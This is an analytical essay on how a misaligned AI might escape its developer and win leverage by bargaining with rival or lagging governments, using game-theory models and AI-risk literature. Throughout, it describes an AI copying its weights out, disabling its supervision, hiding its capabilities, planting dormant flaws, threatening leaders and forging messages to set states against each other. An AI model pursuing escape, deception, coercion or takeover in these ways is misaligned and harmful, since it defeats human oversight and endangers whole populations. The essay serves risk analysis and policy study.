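# How a misaligned AI could exploit rivalry between states for leverage

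## The scenario and the ideas it rests on

An AI system that could not defeat humanity might still gain power by dealing separately with governments that distrust each other. In the simplest version, a company finds that its most capable system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals the company never intended, and prepares to shut it down. The system copies itself out of the company's data centre and contacts a rival government that trails in AI and fears what the leading country will do with its lead. It offers help with weapons research, cyber defence and economic planning, which the company and its home government want to deny the rival. In return it asks for a data centre to run in and protection from anyone who tries to switch it off. The rival's officials could accept without trusting the system, as long as they feared the leading country more.

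The idea that a misaligned AI could exploit rivalry between states is a conjecture about future systems, and it is at least ten years old. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a 2016 essay in which Lukas Gloor imagined an AI sending its source code to foreign governments, preferably "ones who have little to lose and a lot to gain". AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, gives a much fuller version in a piece of fiction called *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* In it, the US president orders the shutdown of a system called Agent-4, which leaks copies of itself onto the internet and writes to leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them that Washington turned against it for refusing to serve American dominance, and more than a dozen governments begin to run it.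 A story like this can show that the steps fit together, but not how likely they are.

### Misalignment, loss of control, weights and compute

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives two examples. In the first, researchers trained an agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so the agent learned to go right, and it still went right when the coin was elsewhere. In the second, people watched a robot arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. Unlike ordinary unreliability, misalignment may get worse as a system becomes more capable,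 since a targeting system that has learned to aim at the wrong things gets better at finding them.

CNAS points out that neither the agent nor the arm had any notion of deceiving anyone. The scenario instead requires a system that understands what its developer wants, pursues a different goal, and knows that the developer will stop it on discovering this. The usual argument that such a system would also seek power is that resources and continued existence help with almost any goal. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or more, and they point to existing systems that knowingly break rules to get a reward.

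Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adopts the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, the system undermines human control, for instance by disabling a shutdown script. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising control, as when a ministry approves every recommendation without reading it. The scenario could involve both. The developer loses control when the system escapes, and the government that takes the system in loses control gradually as it comes to depend on the system's advice.

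Published definitions of loss of control disagree on whether it must be permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared them and proposed three degrees instead. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but can still be contained, with difficulty and perhaps at great expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. An escaped system that every government is hunting might well stay in the bounded category, but containment gets much harder if one government shelters it.

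A model can escape because it is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026 that it would publish the weights of its model Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that companies and governments would be able to run it on their own systems. The same is true of weights that a spy steals or a system leaks. CNAS warns that once a model has copied itself to outside computers and can run there, its operators lose most of their usual means of changing it or shutting it down.

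But an AI's weights do nothing until they are run, and running them takes compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI systems. Agent-4 keeps a lone escape as a last resort because it would end up with little compute and no powerful allies.

### What the system could sell and what it would have to buy

Leverage is the ability to get concessions from someone because refusing would leave them worse off than agreeing. It depends on their outside option, which is what they get if they refuse. Suppose a government expects hackers to do $10 billion of damage to its power grid, and an AI system could cut the damage to $1 billion. The government gains from any deal in which it gives up less than $9 billion in money or favours. If an ally then offers a trustworthy model that would cut the damage to $3 billion, the AI can charge at most $2 billion, because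 its help is worth only that much more than the ally's.

Agent-4 picks its customers by the same logic. The United States and China have strong models of their own and lose little by refusing it. Other countries have nothing comparable and fear that the US will leave them behind. These are lagging states, meaning countries that lack the most capable AI and fear what the leaders will do with theirs.

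The system would mainly offer knowledge and skill. It could do scientific research, including research on AI itself. It could also find security flaws in an enemy's networks and fix those in a customer's, plan military operations, or advise a finance ministry. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, illustrates the appeal of such offers with imaginary chimpanzees that can design vaccines and devise winning military strategies. Even people who know that the chimpanzees might seize power would feel strong pressure to use them, because those who abstain lose elections and fall behind their business and military competitors. Carlsmith adds that a misaligned system's main route to power could be largely peaceful, by providing goods and services that people want.

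The AI would lack nearly everything physical. It needs uninterrupted electricity and chips, and a factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars. It has no legal standing, so it cannot own a building or sue a partner who cheats. It has no soldiers or police to keep people away from the power switch. It would therefore need human partners. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways to obtain human labour, and any of them might work on individuals or criminal groups. A government would be more useful than either, since it can provide the data centre, power supply, legal cover and armed guards together. A host state is a government that knowingly runs or protects an AI system its developer has lost or tried to shut down.

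A misaligned AI would have less need for a host in an economy where machines ran most factories and power plants, because it could then try to take over the machines directly.

### Obedient tools, unstoppable systems and the range between them

In this scenario, a misaligned AI uses the power its hosts give it for its own goals. The hosts may be unable to distinguish it from an obedient AI, and will probably believe that they have acquired a tool. People easily confuse this scenario with one in which a state uses an obedient AI against a rival, say to break into its networks. That is dangerous too, but an obedient AI stops when its owners tell it to, so whatever power it wins belongs to people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a domestic counterpart to the obedient case, in which a few people with exclusive access to very capable systems use them to seize a country.

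The other source of confusion is the idea of an AI so capable that it needs no allies. If a system could overpower all of humanity at once, rivalry between governments would matter little.

Carlsmith makes two points that apply to situations between these cases. First, a system's success at seeking power depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on its own capability. Second, being "better than human" is far short of being "arbitrarily capable". A system could outperform every individual expert and still lose to large organisations of people with good technology, including AI that they have reason to trust.

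The scenario matters over a range of capability. At the lower end, a system must be able to reach a foreign government, keep a copy of itself running, and offer something the government cannot get elsewhere. CNAS judges that as recently as 2025 models lacked the cyber skill and autonomy to escape from reasonably secure environments, but expects rapid progress to make escape a realistic concern. At the upper end, a system could beat a united opposition. Against a divided opposition, a much less capable system might be able to win, or at least become too difficult or damaging to remove.

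The AIs in AI Futures Project's scenario fall within this range. Agent-4 has more than a dozen host states and a partner, a second misaligned system embedded in China's leading AI company. Even so, the pair estimate only a 10 percent chance of takeover, and much of that chance depends on their ability to turn humans against each other. They also have little time, since the United States has far more compute and will soon have a better model. The 10 percent figure is fictional, but the pair's dependence on human division follows from the scenario's assumptions, because without the host states they would lose much of their compute and their access to weapons.

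### Why rivals distrust each other even when both want safety

Within a country, a regulator can hold competing companies to a common safety standard, so a company that obeys knows its competitors must obey too. States have no such authority above them. Each has to look after its own security, and the steps it takes often make others less secure, so they respond in kind and everyone may end up in more danger. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race for advanced AI could make it intense. AI power is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments may reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. The balance could also shift very fast if AI systems speed up AI research, which gives the state that is behind a reason to act early. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and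 Strategy (IAPS), examines an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that takes this reasoning further. They forecast that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone built superintelligence, and would attack the rival's data centres to prevent that.

A shared interest in safety does not remove the fear. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligent system, and that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But two governments that would both like to slow down face a commitment problem: a deal that both want fails because one or both cannot be trusted to keep it later. It is unclear whether they could verify limits on AI, or would accept the monitoring involved. Even careful people disagree about what is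 safe, so the least cautious party may decide the outcome for everyone. People also disagree about how far the United States and China already face this problem. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence and trace the talk of a race mainly to American sources, though they warn that such talk could provoke a real one. A misaligned AI could exploit this distrust directly, because when one government announces that a system is dangerous and nobody should run it, its rival may conclude that the warning is a trick to deny it a powerful technology.

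### The race in late 2026

Several American companies are close together at the frontier. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading US labs against a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. On an index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were an average of four months behind the best closed models in early 2026.

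The size of the American lead over China depends on how it is measured. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 percent, a record low, while Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and other American pressure could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. The lead looks firmer in cyber work, which a misaligned system could readily sell. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performs significantly below the most recent frontier models. Relations between the two countries are also poor. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training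 on American models.

These figures imply that a misaligned AI would have less leverage. A lagging state that can download a model only months behind the best has a decent alternative to a fugitive system. It would need the fugitive system only if those months had brought abilities it could not do without, which might happen if progress accelerates.

A misaligned system in such a world could gain leverage in four main ways. It could offer its services to a lagging state in return for compute and protection. It could make governments bid against each other, so that each concedes more for fear that another will accept its terms first. It could advise both rivals at once, or strike a deal with the AI system that advises the other side. It could also conceal its role in an attack by exploiting the rivals' distrust and the difficulty of attribution (working out who carried out an attack), so that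 one rival blames the other. The worst result would be catalytic war, a war between two powers that a third party provokes.

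## Selling services to a state that has fallen behind

In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman described how an escaped AI might sell useful services to a government, though most of the discussion of takeover deals with hacking and weapons.

### Shulman's sales plan

A capable model might break into the computers its developer uses to monitor and correct it, turn off its own supervision, and copy its weights elsewhere. Next it would contact leaders outside the leading group of countries. Shulman suggests that if the United States and its allies were ahead, it could approach North Korea, China or Russia. It would offer technology to help them catch up, and ask in return for workers and infrastructure to build robots or server farms under its own control. The leaders would have good reason to doubt the offer, so the AI would hand over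 a few things whose benefits they could check immediately. It would also remind them that if they refused, the leading powers would carry on and somebody else might accept.

This scenario depends on Shulman's assumption that the great powers distrust each other too much to take adequate precautions with AI. He reasons that the lagging powers would then trade a great deal for the newest capabilities.

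The AI has its own reasons to want a state to host it. An escaped system has to hide, improve itself and gather resources. The essay *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* points out that these aims conflict, since a large training run is hard to conceal. Shulman concedes that the earliest phase is the most dangerous for the AI, because large server farms are easy to identify and attack. In his example, a model's weights take up 80 terabytes, so a single copy would need about 1,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, though a smaller version with fewer abilities could run on fewer.

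That requirement limits which states the AI could sell to. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation. A poor and isolated state such as North Korea might want the deal badly but have little to offer in return. China has far more compute, but it needs the AI less because it has strong models of its own. The best prospect may be a country with spare energy, money and chips but no frontier developer of its own, and fewer countries fit that description than Shulman's list suggests.

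### Would any government be so foolish?

Patel did not believe a government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, and hoped that even China and Russia would turn down such a "faustian bargain". He found it easier to imagine the AI posing as a criminal gang that wanted to rent some servers. Shulman answered that the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could say it had never agreed to obey the government it was created under, that it had nothing against humanity, and that treating its partners well would take little of its resources. It could also warn that other governments would accept the offer. Shulman expected it to negotiate better than the best human politicians and to have stolen information about the people it was negotiating with.

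Patel is right that a cabinet deciding in one meeting whether to give an unknown AI a robot army would almost certainly refuse. But the AI could instead ask for a few racks of chips and offer a list of weaknesses in the country's air-defence network. Officials could tell themselves that they were studying a captured foreign model under guard. Patel also assumes that a state which refuses stays about as safe as before, but a government that expects a rival to dominate it would not believe that.

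Shulman's reply is weakest where it relies on persuasion. Later in the same interview he says that propaganda is no magic weapon and that people resist persuasion a good deal. The AI's promise of good treatment would also be worth little, since, as he admits, people would have trouble finding out whether it was true. His stronger point, which doesn't depend on persuasive skill, is that a government has to compare the danger of accepting with the danger of refusing, and the danger of refusing may be large.

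### How much risk a frightened state would run

Suppose a state gains G from the deal and runs a risk r of a loss L, which might mean that the AI takes over the country. If the state refuses, it suffers harm D with probability q, for instance because a rival with better AI coerces it. Accepting is worth G − rL and refusing is worth −qD, so the state accepts when

r < (G + qD) / L

If G = 10, D = 30 and L = 100, in arbitrary units, a state that puts the chance of harm at 60 percent will accept any risk below (10 + 18)/100, or 28 percent. If it puts the chance at 10 percent, the limit is 13 percent, even though the AI offers the same technology. Fear of being left behind accounts for 18 of the 28 points in the first case, so a leading country can improve the AI's prospects by alarming its rivals, even if it never deals with the AI itself.

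Some writers on AI policy already describe that fear. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that a country with weaker AI than its adversaries has an unacceptable security deficit, and that middle powers should import frontier AI because they cannot build it. But imports can stop. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. Neither work is about escaped systems, but a government that has lost access this way would probably put q higher.

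Fear could also make a state more careful. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that states at war may rush to deploy poorly aligned systems because losing looks worse than misalignment. They also suggest that a government may instead avoid unpredictable technology because a failure could lose it the war, and they call this subject the most speculative part of their study. Both effects fit the rule. If war doubles the loss from a treacherous AI, from 100 to 200, the frightened state's limit drops from 28 percent to 14 percent, about the same as the calm state's.

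The rule also assumes that accepting the deal eliminates the danger from the rival. If the deal only cuts the chance of harm from 60 percent to 30 percent, the tolerable risk is 19 percent. It would be even lower if the rival bombed the data centre after learning that the AI was running there.

L covers only the host's own loss, which is a larger omission. An AI that grew powerful in one country would endanger the others too. If the loss to the whole world were ten times the host's, the deal would be worth making only at a risk below 2.8 percent, even counting everything the host stood to gain. A host that tolerates a 28 percent risk is imposing most of the danger on people who had no say. If another government would take the system in anyway, refusing avoids only part of the risk, which makes accepting easier to justify.

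Finally, nobody will know r. The officials have to estimate it, and much of their evidence will come from the AI's own behaviour.

### Why neither can rely on the other's promises

A contract that made betrayal impossible would bring r close to zero. The theory of why wars happen explains why such a contract is hard to get. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that fighting destroys things, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein) gives the example of two parties with equal chances of winning a war over some resources, a fifth of which the war would destroy. Each can expect 40 percent of the resources from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than that.

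Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational parties still fail to reach such settlements. They may hide how strong or determined they are to get better terms, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually severe between AI and humanity. He treats humanity as one party, but his reasoning also applies to a single host and the AI in its data centre. In that case, a "war" would consist of the host trying to cut the power and the AI trying to prevent it.

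The first problem is that an AI's strength is hard to judge. Goldstein notes that scores on AI tests do not translate into chances of winning a conflict, and that people have little insight into how a model will pursue its goals. The AI might know more about its chances but be unable to share what it knows. Fearon describes a similar difficulty before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan could not correct the Russians by explaining its plan of attack, because they could then have prepared for it. An AI with a secret method of surviving a shutdown likewise could not use it to demand better terms without telling the host what to fix.

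The AI might prefer to look weak anyway. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) presents a formal model of bargaining between humans and a growing AI. It assumes that people would halt a highly capable system if they recognised it as one. In the model, when such systems are fairly rare and hiding is easy, all of them hide their ability, including the well-meaning ones. The host state's officials would therefore learn very little from a modest performance in their tests.

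The commitment problem would remain even if each side knew everything about the other. Suppose, to put invented numbers on Fearon's model, that a state and an AI are contesting control of the country's computing and industry, worth 1 unit a year. Each year counts for 90 percent of the one before, so the whole future is worth 10. If the state tries to shut the AI down today, the AI has a 20 percent chance of winning, and the state will lose 2 units to damage and lost services either way. Fighting today is therefore worth 8 − 2 = 6 to the state. From next year the AI's chance of winning will be 60 percent, and fighting will be worth only 4 − 2 = 2. The AI could then keep 80 percent of everything, and the state would do no better by fighting. Even if the AI gives up this year's entire unit, the state can expect only 1 plus 90 percent of 2, or 2.8, from waiting, so it should try to shut the AI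 down today.

The AI would willingly promise gentler terms to avoid this, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger, and both sides can see that in advance. The result follows from the growth in the AI's power, not from malice.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such growth. More data and compute improve models fairly predictably, some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AI systems may work on improving themselves. Shulman's deal adds to this growth because the state pays in compute, so every payment makes the AI stronger. Fearon's example of a concession that strengthens the side receiving it is a group of tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin demanded in 1939. The Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and war followed. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in bargains over an AI's off-switch or its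 freedom to improve itself, since any compromise on these also transfers power.

The AI has no more reason to trust the host state than the state has to trust the AI. Once the host's engineers have the designs they were promised, they can cut the power, or keep the weights and retrain the model to obey. The AI may also be unsure who it is dealing with. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AI systems as poorly positioned to know what is true, because people control so much of their situation. A host could feed the AI forged news, and the AI's original developer could pose as a foreign government to see what it would do.

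Such doubts make a deal harder to reach. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers deals between people and misaligned AIs that are still too weak to take over, and argues that an AI needs a more generous offer if it is unsure of receiving what it was promised. A host that doubts the AI will want to offer less, so mutual distrust can prevent a deal that would have suited both. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats the gains from a deal and each side's credibility roughly as factors to be multiplied, so a deal fails if any factor is zero, but a large gain can make up for low trust.

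Unlike a human fugitive, the AI could leave copies of itself elsewhere. Shulman suspects that AI systems would care little about losing one copy, because training constantly creates and destroys copies. If he is right, an AI betrayed by its host would lose only some compute and time. That makes the deal safer for the AI and weakens the host's threat to shut it down.

### Trading in small steps

The obvious remedy is for the AI and the state to exchange small things quickly instead of relying on promises. *A taxonomy of barriers* separates goods that a buyer can verify immediately from those it can judge only later, and favours deals that both sides can complete soon. For example, the AI might name ten security flaws in the host's power grid. Engineers confirm them within a week, and the government provides 100 chips for a month. The AI then improves the yield of a chemical plant and gets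 100 more. Whoever cheats gains one instalment but loses all the later ones, so both sides have a reason to continue as long as future trade is worth more than a single instalment.

Fearon's work gives some support to this. He reports that bargaining over strategic territory leads to war only if the parties cannot divide the land finely enough, so that even the smallest possible transfer causes a jump in one side's chances of victory. If each transfer shifts the odds only slightly, the two sides can adjust the terms as they go.

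The method works only for goods that the host can inspect. Engineers can confirm a list of security flaws, but the AI might plant a flaw in a new control system for the grid, and that flaw could stay dormant for years. Shulman's wider scenario includes AIs that plant such weaknesses in the systems they design. Ten honest instalments would show that the AI is competent but not that the eleventh is safe, since an AI planning to deceive the host later would also behave well while the stakes were small.

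Some steps are also too big to divide. At some point the AI may ask for its own power station, or for control of a robot factory or an air-defence system. Fearon compares this kind of situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated meetings don't help them, because whoever is betrayed will be dead and unable to retaliate. A sheriff would solve their problem, but there is no obvious equivalent for a government and an AI that may outgrow it. Powell (2006) argues more generally that when a dispute looks impossible to divide, the underlying problem is that the parties cannot commit to an agreement.

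The trade also ends when the AI no longer needs the host. In Mohseni's model, an AI that cares nothing for people will give them at most the share of its output that it would lose without them. If the host's technicians and power stations account for 40 percent of what the AI produces, it will give the host up to 40 percent. Once machines have replaced them, it will give nothing unless the host can still do it serious damage. The model treats humanity as a whole, and a single country would be easier to replace. Mohseni concludes that any mechanism for holding the AI to later terms has to be built while people can still stop it, and a host eager for more of the AI's services may keep putting that off.

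A staged exchange can also go badly without anyone cheating. After two years the host's ministries may rely on the system for tax collection, logistics and intelligence, and refusing its next request becomes more painful each month. Kempkey and colleagues think this dependence is most likely in fragile states with long wars, where AI could fill the jobs of missing officials. Mohseni shows that a bargain can be peaceful and acceptable to both parties and still leave the weaker one worse off than if they had never met. A host might take a series of steps that each looked reasonable and end up with an arrangement it would have rejected at the start.

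### When the offer is made to the leader

The discussion so far has treated the state as if it were one person. Fearon and Goldstein make the same simplification, though Fearon thinks that cases where leaders take the benefits of war while citizens bear the costs are very important in practice. An AI looking for a state to host it would have good reason to study where leaders' interests differ from their citizens'.

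A ruler might see a 50 percent chance of dying in a coup. From a selfish point of view, being killed by rebels is as bad as being killed by an AI, so D and L are both 100. With G still at 10, the ruler will accept any risk below 60 percent. If the country faces little danger from abroad, its limit under the same rule is 13 percent. At any risk between the two limits, the ruler gains from a deal that the country should refuse.

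An AI could easily supply what such a ruler wants to buy. It could watch the officer corps, read the opposition's messages and predict protests. *AI-enabled coups will happen first in developing countries* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei helped Uganda and Zambia track opposition leaders. The essay warns that a foreign AI company or government might help a small group seize power in exchange for mining rights. An escaped AI could offer the same help and ask for a data centre in return.

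Shulman adds that the AI could make threats. If it had broken into enough networks, it might know where a president was at any hour, and with stolen money and hired accomplices it could make an assassination threat believable. The president might then give in to save his own life, even if resisting would be better for the country. But such a threat would undermine the AI's plan to sell services, because it would show that the AI is hostile and raise every other government's estimate of r. The president could also respond by handing power to a deputy or asking an ally for help.

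A ruler's personal interest can also lead him to turn the AI down. If he fears coups, he has reason to fear any security service he does not control, including an AI that runs his surveillance. The AI could replace him with someone more obliging and leave the country otherwise unchanged, so the deal may be riskier for him than for his country. He also cannot carry out the deal alone. Grid operators have to connect the power, engineers have to run the chips and soldiers have to guard the site, and any of them might object or tell others. The AI would have the best chance with a frightened ruler whose orders nobody questions and whose country already has the chips.

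## Setting governments against each other as bidders

A government deciding whether to shelter an AI has to guess how much harm a rival might do to it if it refuses. If the AI also approaches the rival, it can increase that danger by helping the rival, then offer the frightened government the same help. Because the governments fear each other, the AI can gain by providing help that leaves them all worse off than if none had accepted it.

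### A game with two states

Suppose an escaped AI makes the same offer to two hostile neighbours, A and B, and each has to decide without knowing the other's choice. The invented numbers below give each state's gain or loss compared with both refusing, after allowing for the chance that the AI turns on its hosts.

| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A 0, B 0 | A −6, B +3 |
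| **A accepts** | A +3, B −6 | A −4, B −4 |

If only one state accepts the AI's offer, it gains more from the AI's weapons research and intelligence than it expects to lose through the AI's treachery. Its neighbour falls behind and must also live next to a stronger AI. If both accept, their military gains mostly cancel out, and the AI has two hosts.

If B refuses, A gets 3 by accepting and 0 by refusing. If B accepts, A gets −4 by accepting and −6 by refusing. A therefore does better by accepting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with −4, when they would have had 0 if both had refused, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. This can happen without any deception, even if both governments know the deals will harm them. Trust doesn't prevent it either, because a state that is certain its neighbour will refuse still gains 3 by accepting.

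The AI can also charge for its help. If it charges each state 1.99 and both accept, each ends up with −5.99, slightly better than the −6 it would get by refusing alone. Both therefore accept, and the AI collects almost 4. At a fee above 2, a state that expected its neighbour to accept would refuse. The fee could consist of chips, electricity or legal protection, though the game leaves out the extra strength that chips would give the AI.

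The AI earns more by serving both states than by serving one, even though serving both does the most damage. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) analyses a seller that makes public offers to several buyers whose purchases affect each other. The seller charges each buyer the most it will pay, so its profit is the total value of the outcome minus the sum of what the buyers would each get by refusing while the others kept their deals. If the AI serves only A, A gets 3 and B gets −6, for a total value of −3. A would get 0 by refusing and B gets −6 anyway, so the profit is −3 + 6 = 3. If the AI serves both, the total value is −8 and each state would get −6 by refusing, so the profit is −8 + 12 = 4. Segal proved that such a seller tends to sell too much whenever its sales harm those who don't buy. The proof assumes that total value depends only on the total amount sold and that sales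 come in equal steps.

### Exclusive deals and payment for not selling

The AI could earn even more by announcing that it will serve only the higher bidder. A gets 3 if it wins, before subtracting its bid, and −6 if B wins, so winning is worth up to 9 to A. The same is true for B. If they bid each other up to almost 9, the winner ends up with nearly −6, barely better than the loser's −6.

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, showed that a seller may earn the most by selling nothing. The seller tells each buyer that the good will go to the rival it fears most unless the buyer pays. Each state in the game would pay almost 6 to prevent that, so the AI could collect almost 12 without providing any service. This scheme is the most profitable whenever a sale would harm the other buyers more (here 6) than it would benefit the buyer (here 3).

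The two states could try to refuse together, which would leave both at 0. Jehiel and colleagues' scheme is designed to break up such pacts. If B refuses to take part, A can buy the service for slightly less than the 3 it is worth to A, making a small profit. Each state therefore has a reason to abandon the pact.

| The AI's offer | Who gets the service | Most the AI can collect | Where each state ends up |
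|---|---|---|---|
| Help for anyone who pays | Both | Almost 4 | Near −6 |
| Help for the higher bidder only | One | Almost 9 | Near −6 |
| No help for anyone, if both pay | Neither | Almost 12 | Near −6 |

The states do equally badly under all three offers, because each would get −6 if it refused while its rival dealt with the AI. The offers that cause less total damage leave more for the AI to take. Segal found more generally that a seller who can choose any scheme arranges the outcome with the highest total value and threatens anyone who refuses with the harshest available punishment.

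Jehiel and colleagues had in mind Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil after the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that other countries might get hold of them or their material. Ukraine agreed to disarm, and in 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid, $350 million for dismantling and a further $200 million from President Clinton. Russia also apparently cancelled about $900 million of Ukraine's debts. The case shows that states will pay a great deal to stop a sale, but it is weaker evidence that a seller can extract money by playing two rivals against each other. Washington and Moscow feared a sale to a third country more than a sale to each other. Ukraine also had its own reasons to disarm, since by one estimate a working arsenal would have cost it more than $5 billion a year.

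An AI would also have trouble keeping the promises these schemes require. The model assumes that the seller has a single indivisible good and can bind itself to the rules it announces, but an AI can copy itself. Once A has paid almost 9 for exclusive service, the AI can secretly offer B help for almost 2. B will accept because −4, less that payment, is still slightly better than −6. A would then be left with about −13. If A foresees this, it will pay no more than 2, and the AI again collects about 4. Segal likewise found that a seller never does better with private offers than with public ones it can commit to. The AI collects less because it can't be trusted, but the states still end up near −6, and both now host it.

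### When joint refusal can hold

The original game changes if a state that accepts alone gets −1 instead of +3, because officials think the danger of hosting the AI slightly outweighs the lead it would give them. If B refuses, A now refuses too, since refusing gives it 0 and accepting gives it −1. If B accepts, A still accepts, since accepting gives it −4 and refusing gives it −6. Joint refusal is now stable, but so is joint acceptance. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

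A's best choice depends on p, its estimate of the chance that B will accept. Refusing is worth −6p to A on average, and accepting is worth −4p − (1 − p), or −1 − 3p, so A should accept if p is above one third. A government that is 70 percent sure that its neighbour will refuse will also refuse, but one that is only 60 percent sure will accept, although both would much rather that nobody accepted.

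In a stag hunt, the AI could therefore win customers without improving its service, by making each government more suspicious of the other. A forged message or a rumour about a new data centre might be enough. Accurate information would also matter more than in the prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors could show A that B was not hosting the AI, A would have no reason to host it. In the prisoner's dilemma, A could still gain 3 by accepting, so inspections would need to be backed by penalties.

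The same problem can arise with many buyers. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) describes a monopolist that asks 100 customers to sign contracts promising never to buy from a competitor. A competitor needs at least 15 customers to cover its costs, so 86 signatures are enough to keep it out. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, and all of them may end up paying monopoly prices for almost no compensation. Small states could reason the same way about an AI that needs only a dozen hosts out of several dozen candidates. A state that expects enough others to accept would still have to deal with the AI if it refused, and it would give up whatever help the AI would have provided.

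That reasoning holds only if no single refusal would make much difference. In *Naked Exclusion: Reply*, Rasmusen and colleagues (2000) stressed that exclusionary contracts are normally too expensive to be profitable and pay off only under limited conditions. In their original model, if one customer's refusal would be enough to let the competitor in, that customer demands full compensation for its loss. A country with one of the few data centres large enough for the AI would be in a similar position, and the AI would have to offer it a lot to agree.

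### When only one state can afford to accept

The game changes if joint acceptance yields −8 for each state and the other original payoffs stay the same. The joint payoff might be this low because each state would then face a neighbour whose AI-run weapons could strike within minutes. A now does best to accept if B refuses, gaining 3, and to refuse if B accepts, because −6 is better than −8. This is the game of chicken, and in its stable outcomes one state accepts and the other refuses.

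Both states want to be the host, so each has a reason to accept first and make sure the other knows. If one promises to refuse, it only encourages the other to accept. If they decide at the same time, A does better by accepting if it thinks the chance of B accepting is below 60 percent. If each accepts with 60 percent probability, there is a 36 percent chance that both accept, which is the worst outcome for them.

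In a stag hunt, the AI gains by falsely convincing each government that the other has already accepted, while in chicken it gains by falsely convincing each that the other has refused. In chicken, each government would then pay almost 3 to be the only host, and the AI would collect almost 6 from two governments that end up near −11. The governments could prevent this by checking with each other, if each believed what the other said.

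No government will know its own payoffs precisely, let alone its rival's, and the two may disagree about which game they are playing. If A thinks it is in a stag hunt and B thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, A may refuse the AI's offer because it trusts B to refuse too, while B accepts. An AI with good intelligence on both governments could know more about each one's intentions than its rival does.

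### Unequal offers, secrecy and deadlines

A seller can break up a stag hunt without spreading suspicion, by paying one buyer to go first. Suppose the AI gives A benefits worth 1.01 on top of its normal service. Accepting alone is now worth 0.01 to A, so A accepts regardless of what B does. Once B learns this, it expects −6 if it refuses and −4 if it joins, so it will pay up to 2 to join. The AI spends 1.01, collects almost 2 and keeps nearly 1. If it had to offer both states the same terms, it would have to pay both to be sure that both accepted, at a total cost of just over 2. Segal and Whinston made a related point in 2000 about exclusionary contracts, showing that a monopolist that can offer customers different terms does not need them to miscoordinate.

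Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, concluded that the effect of banning unequal offers depends on whether buyers become more or less eager to deal when others deal. In the stag hunt, customer A's acceptance raises customer B's benefit from accepting from −1 to +2, which gives B a reason to accept. In chicken, it lowers that benefit from +3 to −2, which gives B a reason to refuse.

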